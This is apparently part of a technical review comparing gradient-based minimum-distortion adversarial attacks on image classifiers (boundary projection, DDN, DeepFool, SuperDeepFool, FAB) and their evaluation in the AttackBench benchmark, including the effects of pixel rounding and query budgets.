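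The next target, with γ_k = 0.85, is 3.4, and BP moves to (1.6, 3). With γ_k = 0.9, it moves to (0.60, 3), at a distortion of 3.06. The target after that is below 3, so BP stops at (0, 3). Four steps have reduced the distortion from 5 to 3, and the minimum is 2.9.

The remaining 0.1 is how far the attack overshot the boundary. Moving within the plane cannot remove it, since every point on the plane is at least a distance r from the original image. This would be a serious flaw if the classifier were perfectly linear. Stage 1 would follow the gradient in a straight line and overshoot, and the resulting change would already be the shortest one on its plane. BP can shorten the change only because the gradient changes direction as the image moves. On ImageNet the gradient evidently changes direction a great deal, because BP starts with a step of 1.4 and ends with a mean distortion of 0.35.

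Real boundaries curve, so a move along the plane sometimes returns the image to its original class. BP then sets a larger target, ε = ‖δ‖/γ_k, and moves along the gradient until it reaches that distance from the original:

z = x_k + ( √(ε² − ‖δ‖² + r²) − r ) · ĝ

Suppose the boundary curved upwards, so that (1.6, 3) was in the original class. With γ_k = 0.9, the target would be 3.4/0.9 ≈ 3.78, and BP would move straight up to (1.6, 3.42). This step may fail to cross the boundary, but Stage 1 has already found an adversarial example, so the attack still succeeds.

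BP therefore still crosses the boundary in both directions, though it is designed to stay mostly on the adversarial side. The changes in distortion get smaller as γ_k approaches 1. A step with γ_k = 0.75 is meant to cut the distortion by a quarter, while the final steps cut it by only a few per cent. This schedule gives BP a much wider range than DDN in a short run.

### Rounding to pixel values

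BP, like DDN, produces images with whole brightness levels. Zhang and colleagues ran BP on ImageNet with three ways of rounding. The attack succeeded on essentially every image in all of them, but the mean distortion differed greatly:

| Rounding | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| After every step | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| After every step, with adapted step lengths | 0.35 | 0.28 |

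When BP rounded only at the end, the 80 extra steps achieved almost nothing. Rounding after every step avoided this, as it does in DDN.

A statistical model explains why rounding matters so much on large images. It describes an update of length ρ in a random direction, applied to an image with n values. If ρ is large, the rounding errors act like independent noise and increase the update's expected squared length from ρ² to ρ² + n/(12 · 255²). For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the added term is about 0.34. If ρ is small, the errors depend on the update. When ρ is below about 0.1, almost every pixel value rounds back to its original value, so the image does not change and the gradient computation is wasted.

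In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) used the same model to find the length at which one effect replaces the other. For images of this size, rounding shortens a random change if its length is below about 0.57 in the units used here. The best attacks on ImageNet end with distortions well below that, so rounding tends to undo them.

BP adapts its steps to compensate for rounding. When the image is back in its original class, BP lengthens any step shorter than 0.1 so that rounding does not erase it. When the image is adversarial, BP searches for the step length at which the rounded image has the intended distortion. Both corrections require only arithmetic on the image and no further gradient computations.

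An attack can also round successfully at the end if it uses the gradient to decide which way each value should go. Bonnet and colleagues round each value up or down to the next whole level, choosing the direction that minimises the squared distortion plus λ times a linear estimate of the classification loss. The loss here is the probability of the correct class minus that of the rival class. Suppose an attack has raised a pixel value by 0.4 of a level. Ordinary rounding would remove this change. Their method instead rounds it up to a full level if λ times the loss gradient at that pixel is below −1, which means that a brighter pixel would help the attack enough to justify the distortion. It then searches for the smallest λ that leaves the image adversarial. The procedure takes one gradient computation and at most 18 forward passes per image.

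On a ResNet-18 network, ordinary rounding ruined FGSM, the iterated sign method, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The gradient-based method improved FGSM and only slightly weakened the other three. So BP's poor result with rounding at the end is probably due more to ordinary rounding than to when the attack rounds.

### Results at 20 and 100 gradient computations

Zhang and colleagues compared BP with FGSM, the iterated sign method, the ℓ2 version of PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DDN, which was the closest competitor. The table below also gives the share of images for which each attack succeeded within a fixed distance (2 on MNIST, 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on ImageNet). Unlike the mean, this share takes failed attacks into account.

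| Dataset | Steps | DDN success | DDN mean distortion | DDN within distance | BP success | BP mean distortion | BP within distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 82% | 1.40 | 70% | 100% | 1.45 | 86% |
| MNIST | 100 | 100% | 1.41 | 87% | 100% | 1.37 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 100% | 0.63 | 74% | 97% | 0.49 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100% | 0.21 | 98% | 97% | 0.30 | 97% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 99% | 1.18 | 5% | 100% | 0.35 | 96% |
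| ImageNet | 100 | 100% | 0.43 | 97% | 100% | 0.28 | 100% |

BP's advantage is clearest on ImageNet. With 20 steps, its mean distortion was already lower than DDN's with 100, and with 100 steps it was 35% lower. BP was also slightly faster, averaging 1.17 seconds per image for 100 steps compared with 1.46 for DDN, although the two programs came from different authors.

On MNIST, DDN's mean at 20 steps looks better than BP's only because it leaves out the 18% of images on which DDN failed. BP succeeded within a distance of 2 on 86% of images in 20 steps, almost the same share as DDN achieved in 100. BP's mean of 1.45 after 20 steps was also lower than those of the older attacks, PGD (1.74 after 100 steps) and Carlini–Wagner (1.94 after five runs of 20 steps).

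DDN did better on CIFAR-10 at 100 steps, with a mean distortion of 0.21 against BP's 0.30. It also succeeded on every image, while BP failed on 3%. The mean excludes those failures, which are probably difficult images, so DDN's real lead is probably larger than the difference between the means. BP's success rate was 97% at both budgets. Stage 2 starts only when the label has changed, so on the remaining images Stage 1 must have failed to cross the boundary even in 100 steps, and better refinement in Stage 2 could not have helped.

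### Does the large improvement hold up?

Part of BP's lead comes from the rounding requirement. When Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks without rounding, BP still led on ImageNet, with mean distortions of 0.20 at 20 steps and 0.16 at 100, compared with 0.76 and 0.28 for DDN. But the other attacks did much better than they had with rounding. DDN's share of successes within a distance of 1 rose from 5% to 95% at 20 steps. PGD's share at 100 steps rose from 0% to 61%, and that of Carlini–Wagner with five runs of 20 steps rose from 0% to 23%.

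Without rounding, BP also had a lower mean distortion than DDN on CIFAR-10 at 100 steps (0.18 against 0.20), but it again failed on 3% of images. If those images needed changes longer than about 0.85 on average, DDN's mean over the full set would be as good or better. Neither attack therefore has a clear lead on CIFAR-10.

The settings of the competing attacks are a bigger concern. Zhang and colleagues tuned BP for 20 steps but ran DDN with its default settings. Rony and colleagues had chosen those settings for 100 steps, and they keep DDN's distortion from falling much below 0.40 in 20 steps. The comparison at 100 steps is fairer to DDN, and BP's lead on ImageNet is much smaller there.

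PGD's step length on ImageNet was 3, about ten times the distortion that BP needed. When the allowed radius is 1, a step of that length gives the newest gradient three times as much weight as all the earlier steps combined, and the projection then scales the total back to the radius. PGD can therefore hardly build on its earlier steps. The iterated sign method had a similar problem. Its step of 0.08 is about 20 brightness levels, while its mean distortion of 4.90 corresponds to a change of about 2.4 levels per pixel value. A single step could push every pixel to its limit, which probably explains why 100 steps were no better than 20.

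The comparison favoured these two attacks in another respect, because each ran several times with different radii, but the counts of 20 and 100 gradient computations cover only one run. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that Carlini–Wagner normally needs more iterations than they allowed.

Maho and colleagues reduced both problems by searching for the best settings for each image. They ran PGD, Carlini–Wagner and their variant of BP on EfficientNet, a network for classifying photographs, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They rounded the results at the end by the method of Bonnet and colleagues, so rounding did not disadvantage only the older attacks. They then measured the distortion needed to halve the network's accuracy. With a large budget, all three attacks reached the same value, but BP reached it fastest. BP's advantage over PGD and Carlini–Wagner is thus mainly speed, at least on this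 network. The test did not include DDN, and it is not a fully independent check because Teddy Furon is an author of both papers.

DDN may also be a weaker baseline than it appears in the table. In tests by Bonnet and colleagues with 100 gradient computations per image, DDN did worse than PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and on ResNet-50 it did worse than even the iterated sign method. DDN used ordinary rounding after each step, which Bonnet and colleagues suspect disrupts its control of the radius, while the other attacks used gradient-based rounding. They also split DDN's budget into two runs of 50 steps with different step lengths, which would have left fewer steps for refinement. Still, Zhang and colleagues had ranked DDN well ahead of all these attacks on ImageNet, so the order evidently depends on the rounding and the settings.

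The choice of networks also limits the conclusions. The MNIST network had only four layers, and the CIFAR-10 network had nine convolutional layers. Only the ImageNet network, InceptionV3, was a large model of a kind commonly used at the time. None of the three had any defence, whereas an attack used in adversarial training has to work on a network that is becoming robust.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the attacks on defended networks, where BP's lead was mostly smaller. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, BP's mean distortion was 0.94 with 20 steps and 0.88 with 100. DDN's was slightly lower, at 0.92 and 0.87, but it failed on 3% of images at 20 steps, so the attacks were about equal. The extra 80 steps reduced the distortion by only about 6% for either attack, compared with 39% for BP and two thirds for DDN on the undefended network. One likely reason is that the defended network's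 boundary was further away, so DDN's starting radius of 1 was already close to the right value.

On a PGD-trained MNIST network, BP kept an advantage at 20 steps, succeeding on 100% of images while DDN succeeded on only 43%. With 100 steps, both attacks always succeeded, with mean distortions of 2.00 for BP and 2.12 for DDN. On ImageNet, the defended network was an InceptionV3 trained on adversarial examples made against other models. BP reached a distortion of 0.35 in 20 steps, almost equal to DDN's 0.34 in 100. BP's fivefold saving in steps holds on large ImageNet networks, but the CIFAR-10 results show no similar saving on robust networks.

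When Zhang and colleagues published the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2021, they still claimed in the abstract that BP improves on existing methods "by a large margin". The results above come from the 2019 preprint, which uses α = 2, while Maho and colleagues cite the journal version for a value of 0.03. The settings may therefore have changed between versions, and the journal's results may differ from those above.

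The preprint's comparison omits several strong competitors from 2019. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* also follows the boundary, stepping to a linear estimate of it and biasing each step to stay close to the original image. *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack* (Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman, 2019) reported average distances similar to or better than those of the leading attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the largest gains on the most difficult images. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel and Rauber) presented gradient attacks that needed almost no tuning and fewer queries than the best existing ones, and tested them on six models. The comparison also omits DeepFool, although it was already known as a very fast attack. Maho and colleagues later used DeepFool's distance estimate to speed up BP.

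## DeepFool and SuperDeepFool

DeepFool has no step length to tune, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it usually reached the decision boundary in fewer than three iterations. Boundary projection (BP) and DDN typically run for 20 to 100. But DeepFool's changes to an image are often two or three times as long as those that slower attacks find. Two later attacks, SuperDeepFool and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), keep DeepFool's basic step and add a pull towards the original image. In its developers' tests, SuperDeepFool needed about 1.2 to 2.3 times as many gradients as DeepFool.

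### Stepping to a linearised boundary

Suppose there are two classes and the sign of f decides between them. Near the current input x_i, DeepFool treats f as linear, so that a change r turns the score into f(x_i) + ∇f(x_i)·r. It then looks for the shortest r that makes this zero. The product ∇f·r is never larger than ‖∇f‖·‖r‖, so r must have a length of at least

|f(x_i)| / ‖∇f(x_i)‖

This is the distance to the linearised boundary, and r can be that short only if it lies along the gradient. The step is therefore

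r_i = −f(x_i) · ∇f(x_i) / ‖∇f(x_i)‖²

DeepFool repeats this step until the label changes, as in the earlier curved example. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is Newton's method for finding a root of f. It converges quickly, but the boundary contains many roots, and the method has no particular tendency to find the one nearest the starting point.

With many classes there is a boundary for each rival class. Let Z_i be the score of class i and y the original class. DeepFool computes w_i = ∇Z_i − ∇Z_y for every rival and estimates the distance to its boundary as

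d_i = (Z_y − Z_i) / ‖w_i‖

DeepFool steps towards the rival with the smallest d_i, by (Z_y − Z_i)·w_i/‖w_i‖². This rival may not be the class with the second-highest score. A rival whose score is 2 below the current class's, with a gradient difference of length 4, is 0.5 away, whereas one whose score is 1 below, with a gradient difference of length 1, is 1 away. DeepFool repeats the comparison at every step, so its target can change.

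Newton's method can also approach the boundary without ever crossing it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final change by 1.02.

In 2015, DeepFool was a large advance in speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while an older penalty-based attack took more than 50 seconds and found slightly larger changes. FGSM took 0.18 seconds but made much larger changes.

### Two conditions for the shortest change

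The shortest change that alters the label ends on the decision boundary and is perpendicular to it there. If it went past the boundary, one could shorten it and still alter the label. If it met the boundary at another angle, one could slide its end point along the boundary to bring it closer to the original image. On a smooth boundary, both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a longer change that reaches a more distant part of the boundary can also satisfy them.

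Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, checked DeepFool against both conditions. To test the first, they shrank DeepFool's changes on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and measured how many still fooled the network. If the changes had ended on the boundary, success would have dropped as soon as the shrinking began, but it dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length. The factor of 1.02 explains only a small part of this overshoot. Most of it probably occurs because DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point, however far beyond the boundary that is.

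For the second condition, they computed the cosine of the angle between the change and the gradient at its end point. That gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so a perfect change would score 1. DeepFool averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 on the ResNet-18 and 0.21 on the larger WideResNet-28-10. A cosine of 0.14 means an angle of 82°, so the change runs almost parallel to the boundary. Each DeepFool step follows the gradient at its own starting point, and on a large network those gradients evidently differ greatly from the one at the end point.

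On undefended networks, moving in the wrong direction usually adds more to DeepFool's distortion than overshooting the boundary does. A line search, which shortens the finished perturbation until it just reaches the boundary, cut DeepFool's distortion on the WideResNet from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without one.

### How SuperDeepFool corrects the direction

SuperDeepFool alternates between DeepFool and a projection:

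1. Run DeepFool from the current input until the label changes. Call the result x̃.
2. Compute w, the gradient of the new class's score minus that of the original class's score, at x̃.
3. Keep only the part of the total change that lies along w: x_new = x + ((x̃ − x)·w/‖w‖²) · w, where x is the original image.
4. If the network still misclassifies x_new, stop. Otherwise return to line 1 from x_new.

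The projection in line 3 multiplies the length of the change by the cosine that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured. When the cosine is low, the change becomes much shorter and the input usually returns to its original class, so DeepFool has to run again. The projected input is also the point v that BP moves towards in its second stage. BP moves only part of the way to v at each step, to try to keep the input adversarial, while SuperDeepFool moves all the way and then uses DeepFool to make the input adversarial again if necessary.

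A curved boundary in two dimensions shows the effect. The score is f(x) = x2 − 2 − (x1 − 4)²/8, and the attack starts at the origin, where f = −4. The boundary is a parabola, and its nearest point to the origin is (1.62, 2.71), at a distance of 3.156.

In the first round, DeepFool moves to (2, 2), then to (2.2, 2.4), and then to (2.202, 2.404), which is practically on the boundary. This point is 3.260 from the original input, 3.3% farther than necessary. The gradient there is (0.45, 1), at an angle of 18° to the change. Projecting the change onto that gradient gives (1.27, 2.82), where f = −0.11, so the input is back in its original class.

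In the second round, DeepFool makes a short move and reaches the boundary again at (1.32, 2.90). The distance is now 3.184, an excess of 0.9%, and the angle has halved to 9°. The projection gives (1.75, 2.61), again slightly inside the original class. One more run of DeepFool brings the input to the boundary at (1.76, 2.63), with an excess of 0.2%.

The end point lands alternately on either side of the nearest point, and its sideways error roughly halves each round. The parabola bends there like a circle of radius 6.3, which is about twice the nearest point's distance from the origin. On a boundary that bends away from the image, as this one does, each round multiplies a small sideways error by the ratio of that distance to the radius. If the radius were smaller than the distance, the error would grow and the method would move away from the nearest point. SuperDeepFool therefore depends on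 boundaries being fairly flat. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite earlier measurements that found a small mean curvature around data points, but a small mean does not rule out sharp curvature in a few directions.

On this parabola, every projection lands in the original class, so with exact arithmetic the loop would never end. In practice, DeepFool overshoots slightly, which ends the loop once the perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the decision boundary. In the paper's experiments, the method usually finished within five or six rounds.

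Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried other ways of alternating DeepFool steps with projections on a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool alone gave a median distortion of 0.15 with 14 gradients. One DeepFool step per projection gave 0.13 with 22, three steps gave 0.11 with 30, and running DeepFool to the boundary before projecting gave 0.10 with 32. Three projections after each DeepFool step did worse than one (0.14 with 26). They suspect that repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

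Even the full method does not meet the second condition closely. Its average cosine was 0.72 on the ResNet-18 and 0.80 on the WideResNet, which correspond to angles of 44° and 37°. Some of this angle may come from kinks in the boundary and from limits on pixel values, which can prevent a perpendicular change, but with angles this large, shorter changes may still be possible.

### What the convergence results cover

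Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give three propositions, all for smooth functions. One is that DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the boundary if the boundary is close enough, the gradient never becomes too small, and the gradient's direction and size change slowly enough. That point can be anywhere on the nearby boundary, and the perturbation that reaches it need not be perpendicular to the boundary.

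Another proposition states that repeated projections without any DeepFool steps converge either to a change that lies along the gradient at its end point or to no change at all. Each projection shortens the change unless it is already aligned with the gradient, so repeated projections can lead back to the original image. Even an aligned change may end well short of the boundary.

The remaining proposition, taken from earlier work, shows why the gradient is a reasonable direction to follow. For any chosen angle, the gradient at a point close enough to the boundary is within that angle of the perpendicular at the nearest boundary point. How close the point must be depends on the network.

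The evidence for SuperDeepFool is mainly experimental, because none of these results shows that alternating the two operations converges or finds the shortest change. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that even a local guarantee for the whole algorithm needs further analysis.

### FAB: blending two projections

FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, mixes the same two moves in every step instead of alternating between them. It linearises the boundary at x_i, as DeepFool does, and projects both the current input and the original image onto the result:

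x_{i+1} = (1 − α) · P(x_i) + α · P(x)

P(z) is the point of the linearised boundary nearest to z. With α = 0, this is DeepFool's step. With α = 1 and x_i already on the boundary, it is SuperDeepFool's projection, apart from the pixel limits. FAB sets α to the distance from x_i to the linearised boundary, divided by the sum of that distance and the original image's distance, and caps it at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The pull towards the original therefore weakens as x_i nears the boundary. The linear estimate there is most accurate around x_i and least reliable further away.

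The projection also satisfies the limits on pixel values exactly. Suppose an image has two pixels, at 0.9 and 0.5, and the boundary is x1 + x2 = 1.8. DeepFool's perpendicular step adds 0.2 to each and gives (1.1, 0.7). Clipping the first pixel to 1 leaves a sum of 1.7, short of the boundary. FAB instead finds (1, 0.8), the nearest boundary point that is a valid image. The calculation takes about as long as sorting the pixels, much less than a pass through a large network.

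FAB moves slightly beyond the linearised boundary so that it crosses the real one sooner. Whenever it finds an adversarial example, it saves it, moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues. At the end, a short search along the line to the original removes most of the remaining overshoot. The attack can also restart from random points.

These additions made FAB much stronger than DeepFool. Over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, each at five ℓ2 radii, average robust accuracy was 56% under DeepFool, 45% under PGD with 100 restarts, and 36% under FAB with ten restarts. On a subset of ImageNet, however, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB, with robust accuracy of 32% under PGD, 33% under FAB, and 46% under DeepFool.

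Unlike PGD, FAB and DeepFool's step are also unaffected by the scale of a network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies their differences and the gradients of those differences equally, so the estimated distance stays the same. But scaling up the scores can make the cross-entropy gradient that PGD normally uses vanish. On one CIFAR-10 defence, PGD left a robust accuracy of 90.2%. Dividing the scores by a million, which changes no predictions, reduced that to between 2.5% and 12.9%, depending on PGD's step length. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling.

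FAB needs more computation as the number of classes grows, because it computes a gradient for each class to find the nearest boundary. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a variant reduces the computation by considering only one chosen rival class at a time.

### Distortion for a given number of gradients

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared SuperDeepFool with these attacks and with ALMA, which uses an augmented Lagrangian method to adjust its penalty weight during the run. They ran the fixed-length attacks for 100 and 1,000 iterations and reported the better result. The table shows median ℓ2 distortions, with average gradient counts in brackets.

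| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, adversarially trained | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) | 5.31 (43) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) | 1.37 (52) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) | 1.26 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) | 3.34 (10,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) |
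| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) | 1.46 (1,000) |

The improvement over DeepFool is large and consistent. On CIFAR-10, 11 extra gradients cut the median distortion by about two thirds.

SuperDeepFool's lead in distortion over the other attacks is much smaller. On the undefended networks, it beat the best of them by 0.01, with figures rounded to two decimals. Its line search makes as much difference, lowering the CIFAR-10 result from 0.10 to 0.09. On a CIFAR-10 network that Rony and colleagues had trained with DDN, ALMA was slightly better, at 0.71 against 0.73.

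The robust MNIST network, which its developers had trained for provable robustness, is the clearest exception. ALMA's median distortion was 8% lower than SuperDeepFool's, though it used 1,000 gradients to SuperDeepFool's 52. Both succeeded on every image. FMN's median was also slightly lower than SuperDeepFool's, but it failed on 11% of images. DeepFool failed on 7% and produced changes almost four times as long as SuperDeepFool's. ALMA is therefore still the better choice for getting the best estimate of this network's robustness, despite being slower.

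The gradient counts probably exaggerate SuperDeepFool's speed advantage. ALMA, FMN and DDN are listed with the full budgets they received, but they may have come close to their final distortions much sooner, as FMN usually did in Pintor and colleagues' tests. FAB's gradients also seem to be counted differently across datasets. The counts come to ten gradients per iteration on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and the 900 on ImageNet would fit 100 iterations against each of nine rival classes.

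DeepFool's count of 14 gradients also needs careful interpretation. The attack typically takes fewer than four iterations, so it must compute several gradients per iteration, presumably for different classes. Running times avoid this problem. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool took 0.48 seconds, about a third as long as the next fastest attack, FMN, which took 1.42. ALMA took 1.71 seconds and FAB 2.33.

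The comparison omits BP, and the table's numbers cannot be compared with BP's main results, which Zhang and colleagues measured after rounding pixel values to whole brightness levels. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues clip pixel values to the valid range but do not mention rounding, which could erase most of a change as small as 0.09 on an ImageNet image. Rounding matters for an attacker who has to save an image file, but less in adversarial training, where the network can receive unrounded values.

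A crude attack can also skew comparisons between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small region. DeepFool's median distortion was 0.90 with pooling and 0.40 without, which would suggest that pooling more than doubles robustness. SuperDeepFool's medians were much closer, at 0.21 and 0.16. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the same criticism of FGSM when they introduced DeepFool.

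### Stopping on success

DeepFool stops when it first changes the label, and SuperDeepFool stops when a projected input remains misclassified. DDN, FMN, ALMA and FAB instead run for a fixed number of steps and return the best adversarial example they found.

SuperDeepFool stops when it succeeds, so it saves computation on easy images and can continue on hard ones without a preset number of iterations. FMN and ALMA use a fixed number, which has to suit both. On the robust MNIST network, cutting FMN from 1,000 iterations to 100 lowered its success rate from 89% to 68%, and the same cut quadrupled ALMA's median distortion.

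The disadvantage is that the user cannot directly control how much computation SuperDeepFool uses. Ending it early may leave an image without an adversarial example, and once it has stopped, more computation cannot easily improve the result, whereas FAB can keep refining after its first success. Run lengths also vary between images, and a batch of images attacked together takes as long as its slowest image. An average of 25 gradients per image can therefore understate the waiting time, unless the program replaces finished images with new ones or limits the number of rounds.

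Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues limited SuperDeepFool to ten rounds when they added it to AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for measuring robust accuracy. They first used it to replace the slowest attack, the targeted version of APGD. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, this reduced the average computation on six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by between 23% and 65%. Measured robust accuracy was the same or lower on five networks, but it rose from 67.6% to 68.4% on the sixth, so the faster set missed some adversarial examples that the original set found. Keeping all four attacks and adding SuperDeepFool as a fifth avoids this risk, and still made the evaluation up to twice as fast. They also used SuperDeepFool for adversarial training.

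Two benchmarks that could have provided independent evidence on SuperDeepFool did not test it. Cinà and colleagues tested FAB and DeepFool in AttackBench, where DeepFool ranked among the worst ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. The 2026 benchmark by Scionis and colleagues omits FAB, DeepFool and SuperDeepFool from its pool of minimum-distortion attacks. It includes ALMA, which received the full 1,000 queries allowed for a single run in every ℓ2 ensemble. Testing SuperDeepFool against ALMA on those networks, with queries counted the same way, would show whether its small lead in distortion is real.

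## Comparing attacks at the same query budget

DDN did well in Zhang and colleagues' tests but poorly in Bonnet and colleagues' tests. Cinà and colleagues trace such conflicts to differences in how researchers test attacks. Some report the success rate at one radius and others the median distortion, often on different networks. Many use rewritten versions of an attack that behave differently from the original code. Attacks may also receive unequal amounts of computation even when their step counts match. In response, Cinà and colleagues built a benchmark, AttackBench, that gives every attack the same networks, images and maximum number of queries.

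### How AttackBench limits computation

AttackBench covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, drawn from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. Cinà and colleagues ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 networks and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. Each attack can use up to 2,000 queries per image, which allows 1,000 steps if each step takes one forward and one backward pass.

AttackBench enforces the limit without changing any attack's code by wrapping the network in software that counts the passes. Once an attack uses up its queries on an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example the attack has tried, because some attacks return only the last one.

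Fixed-radius attacks can be compared on distortion only after a search for the smallest radius at which they succeed. Cinà and colleagues run each attack at ten radii, starting at 1 for ℓ2. They double the radius after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one radius that fails and one that succeeds, then bisect between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so PGD gets about 100 steps at each radius.

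### The optimality score

For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest distortion that any of the attacks found. These pooled distances stand in for the true minimum. The optimality score measures how close an attack comes to them:

score = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the network's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the radius at which robust accuracy reaches zero under the pooled distances. A is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against radius, from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the pooled distances. An attack that matches the pooled distance on every image scores 1, or 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

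Suppose a network classifies four images out of five correctly, and two attacks find these distances:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Pooled best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | fails | 1.0 |

The accuracy ρ is 0.8 and ε₀ is 1.0. Each image counts as correctly classified up to the distance in the table, so the area is the sum of the distances, each capped at ε₀, divided by five. The area is 0.46 for attack A, 0.52 for attack B and 0.44 for the pool. Attack A scores 0.34/0.36 ≈ 94% and attack B scores 0.28/0.36 ≈ 78%.

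Failing on image 4 doesn't lower attack B's score, because the pooled distance there equals ε₀ and even the best attack gains nothing from that image. The most difficult image also affects the comparison on every other image, because it sets ε₀. If image 4 needed a distortion of 3.0 instead of 1.0, attack A would score 99% and attack B 95%, although two of B's distances would still be 50% longer than the best. In AttackBench, a single unusually robust image affects the comparison on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Attacks with high scores only a few points apart can therefore differ considerably in distortion.

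### DDN and DeepFool on CIFAR-10

In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DDN came first with an average score of 92.9, level with APGD. DeepFool from the Foolbox library scored 40.6, the eighth-lowest average among 42 implementations. The averages hide large differences between the networks, as these results from Cinà and colleagues show:

| Attack (library) | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Obfuscated gradients | Adversarial training with augmented data | Average |
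|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD (original) | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| FMN (AdvLib) | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| ALMA (AdvLib) | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

Most of the gap between FAB and the leaders comes from the network with obfuscated gradients, whose defence makes its gradients unhelpful to attackers. Without that network, FAB would average 94.0, second only to DDN at 95.3. ALMA did better than DDN on the undefended network and the one trained with augmented data, but its results on two unusual defences kept it out of the top five. For someone choosing an attack for ordinary adversarially trained networks, the columns for those networks are more useful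 than the average.

The listed running times are 278 seconds for DDN and 21 seconds for DeepFool. Each is the time on the network where that attack was slowest, and appears to cover a batch of 128 images. On the undefended network, DDN took 262 seconds and DeepFool 21, so DeepFool was about 12 times faster. But on the network with a certified defence, DeepFool averaged almost 1,000 forward passes and took nearly as long as DDN.

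The original DeepFool code used far fewer queries than the Foolbox version. On the undefended network both scored 67.2, but the original took 4 forward and 24 backward passes, while Foolbox took 81 and 80. The optimality score doesn't reflect this difference because it treats all query counts below 2,000 the same.

Some low scores are also hard to explain. The TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it had no gradient to follow. It succeeded on 5.2% of images on the undefended network, probably those the network already got wrong. The formula should give it a score near zero, but the detailed results list 66.2, almost the same as DeepFool's score. DeepFool succeeded on every image on that network, so whatever caused the APGD discrepancy may not have affected DeepFool's score.

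### The same attack in two libraries

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet, the AdvLib version of APGD scored 95.9 in ℓ2 and 97.0 in ℓ∞, while the original code scored 36.2 and 39.1. Cinà and colleagues note that the two versions use different losses by default. The original uses cross-entropy, and AdvLib uses a ratio of logit differences, which does not change when all the logits are multiplied by the same factor.

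In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 with the original code and about 26 in the ART library. The ART version starts five times at each radius where the original starts once, so it runs out of queries before it has tried the smaller radii. Some implementations of FAB and Carlini–Wagner also waste queries, though fewer, because they compute the gradients of two logits in separate backward passes when a single pass can give the gradient of their difference.

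The largest ℓ2 gap on CIFAR-10 is for PGD without a random start, one of the simplest attacks. Its score averaged about 88 in Foolbox and 23 in ART, and on one network the scores were 95.0 and 0.7.

Even DDN's scores vary between its two versions in AdvLib. One is labelled "NQ", presumably for "no quantisation", meaning that it skips the rounding to whole brightness levels. On the network trained for unseen attacks, the NQ version scored 98.0 and the other scored 82.4. On the network trained with augmented data, the two were almost equal. The difference fits the earlier evidence that rounding matters most when distortions are small.

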